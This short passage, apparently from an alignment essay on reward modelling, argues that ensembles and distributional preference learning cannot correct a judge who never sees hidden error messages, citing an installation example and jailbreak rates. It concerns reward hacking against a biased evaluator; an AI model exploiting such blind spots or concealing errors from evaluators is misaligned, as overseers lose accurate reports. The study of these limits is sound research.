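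The objection does not apply equally to every method. Ensembles can help with unfamiliar answers, where their members disagree, and distributional preference learning reduced the jailbreak rate because some evaluators had labelled harmful answers as bad. In both cases the data contained signs of a problem that a single average score concealed, but the data contain no sign of the hidden error messages. Horwitz and colleagues call it an open question whether a risk-sensitive policy can make up for a systematically biased judge. In the installation example it can't, and developers would do better to show evaluators the missing log.
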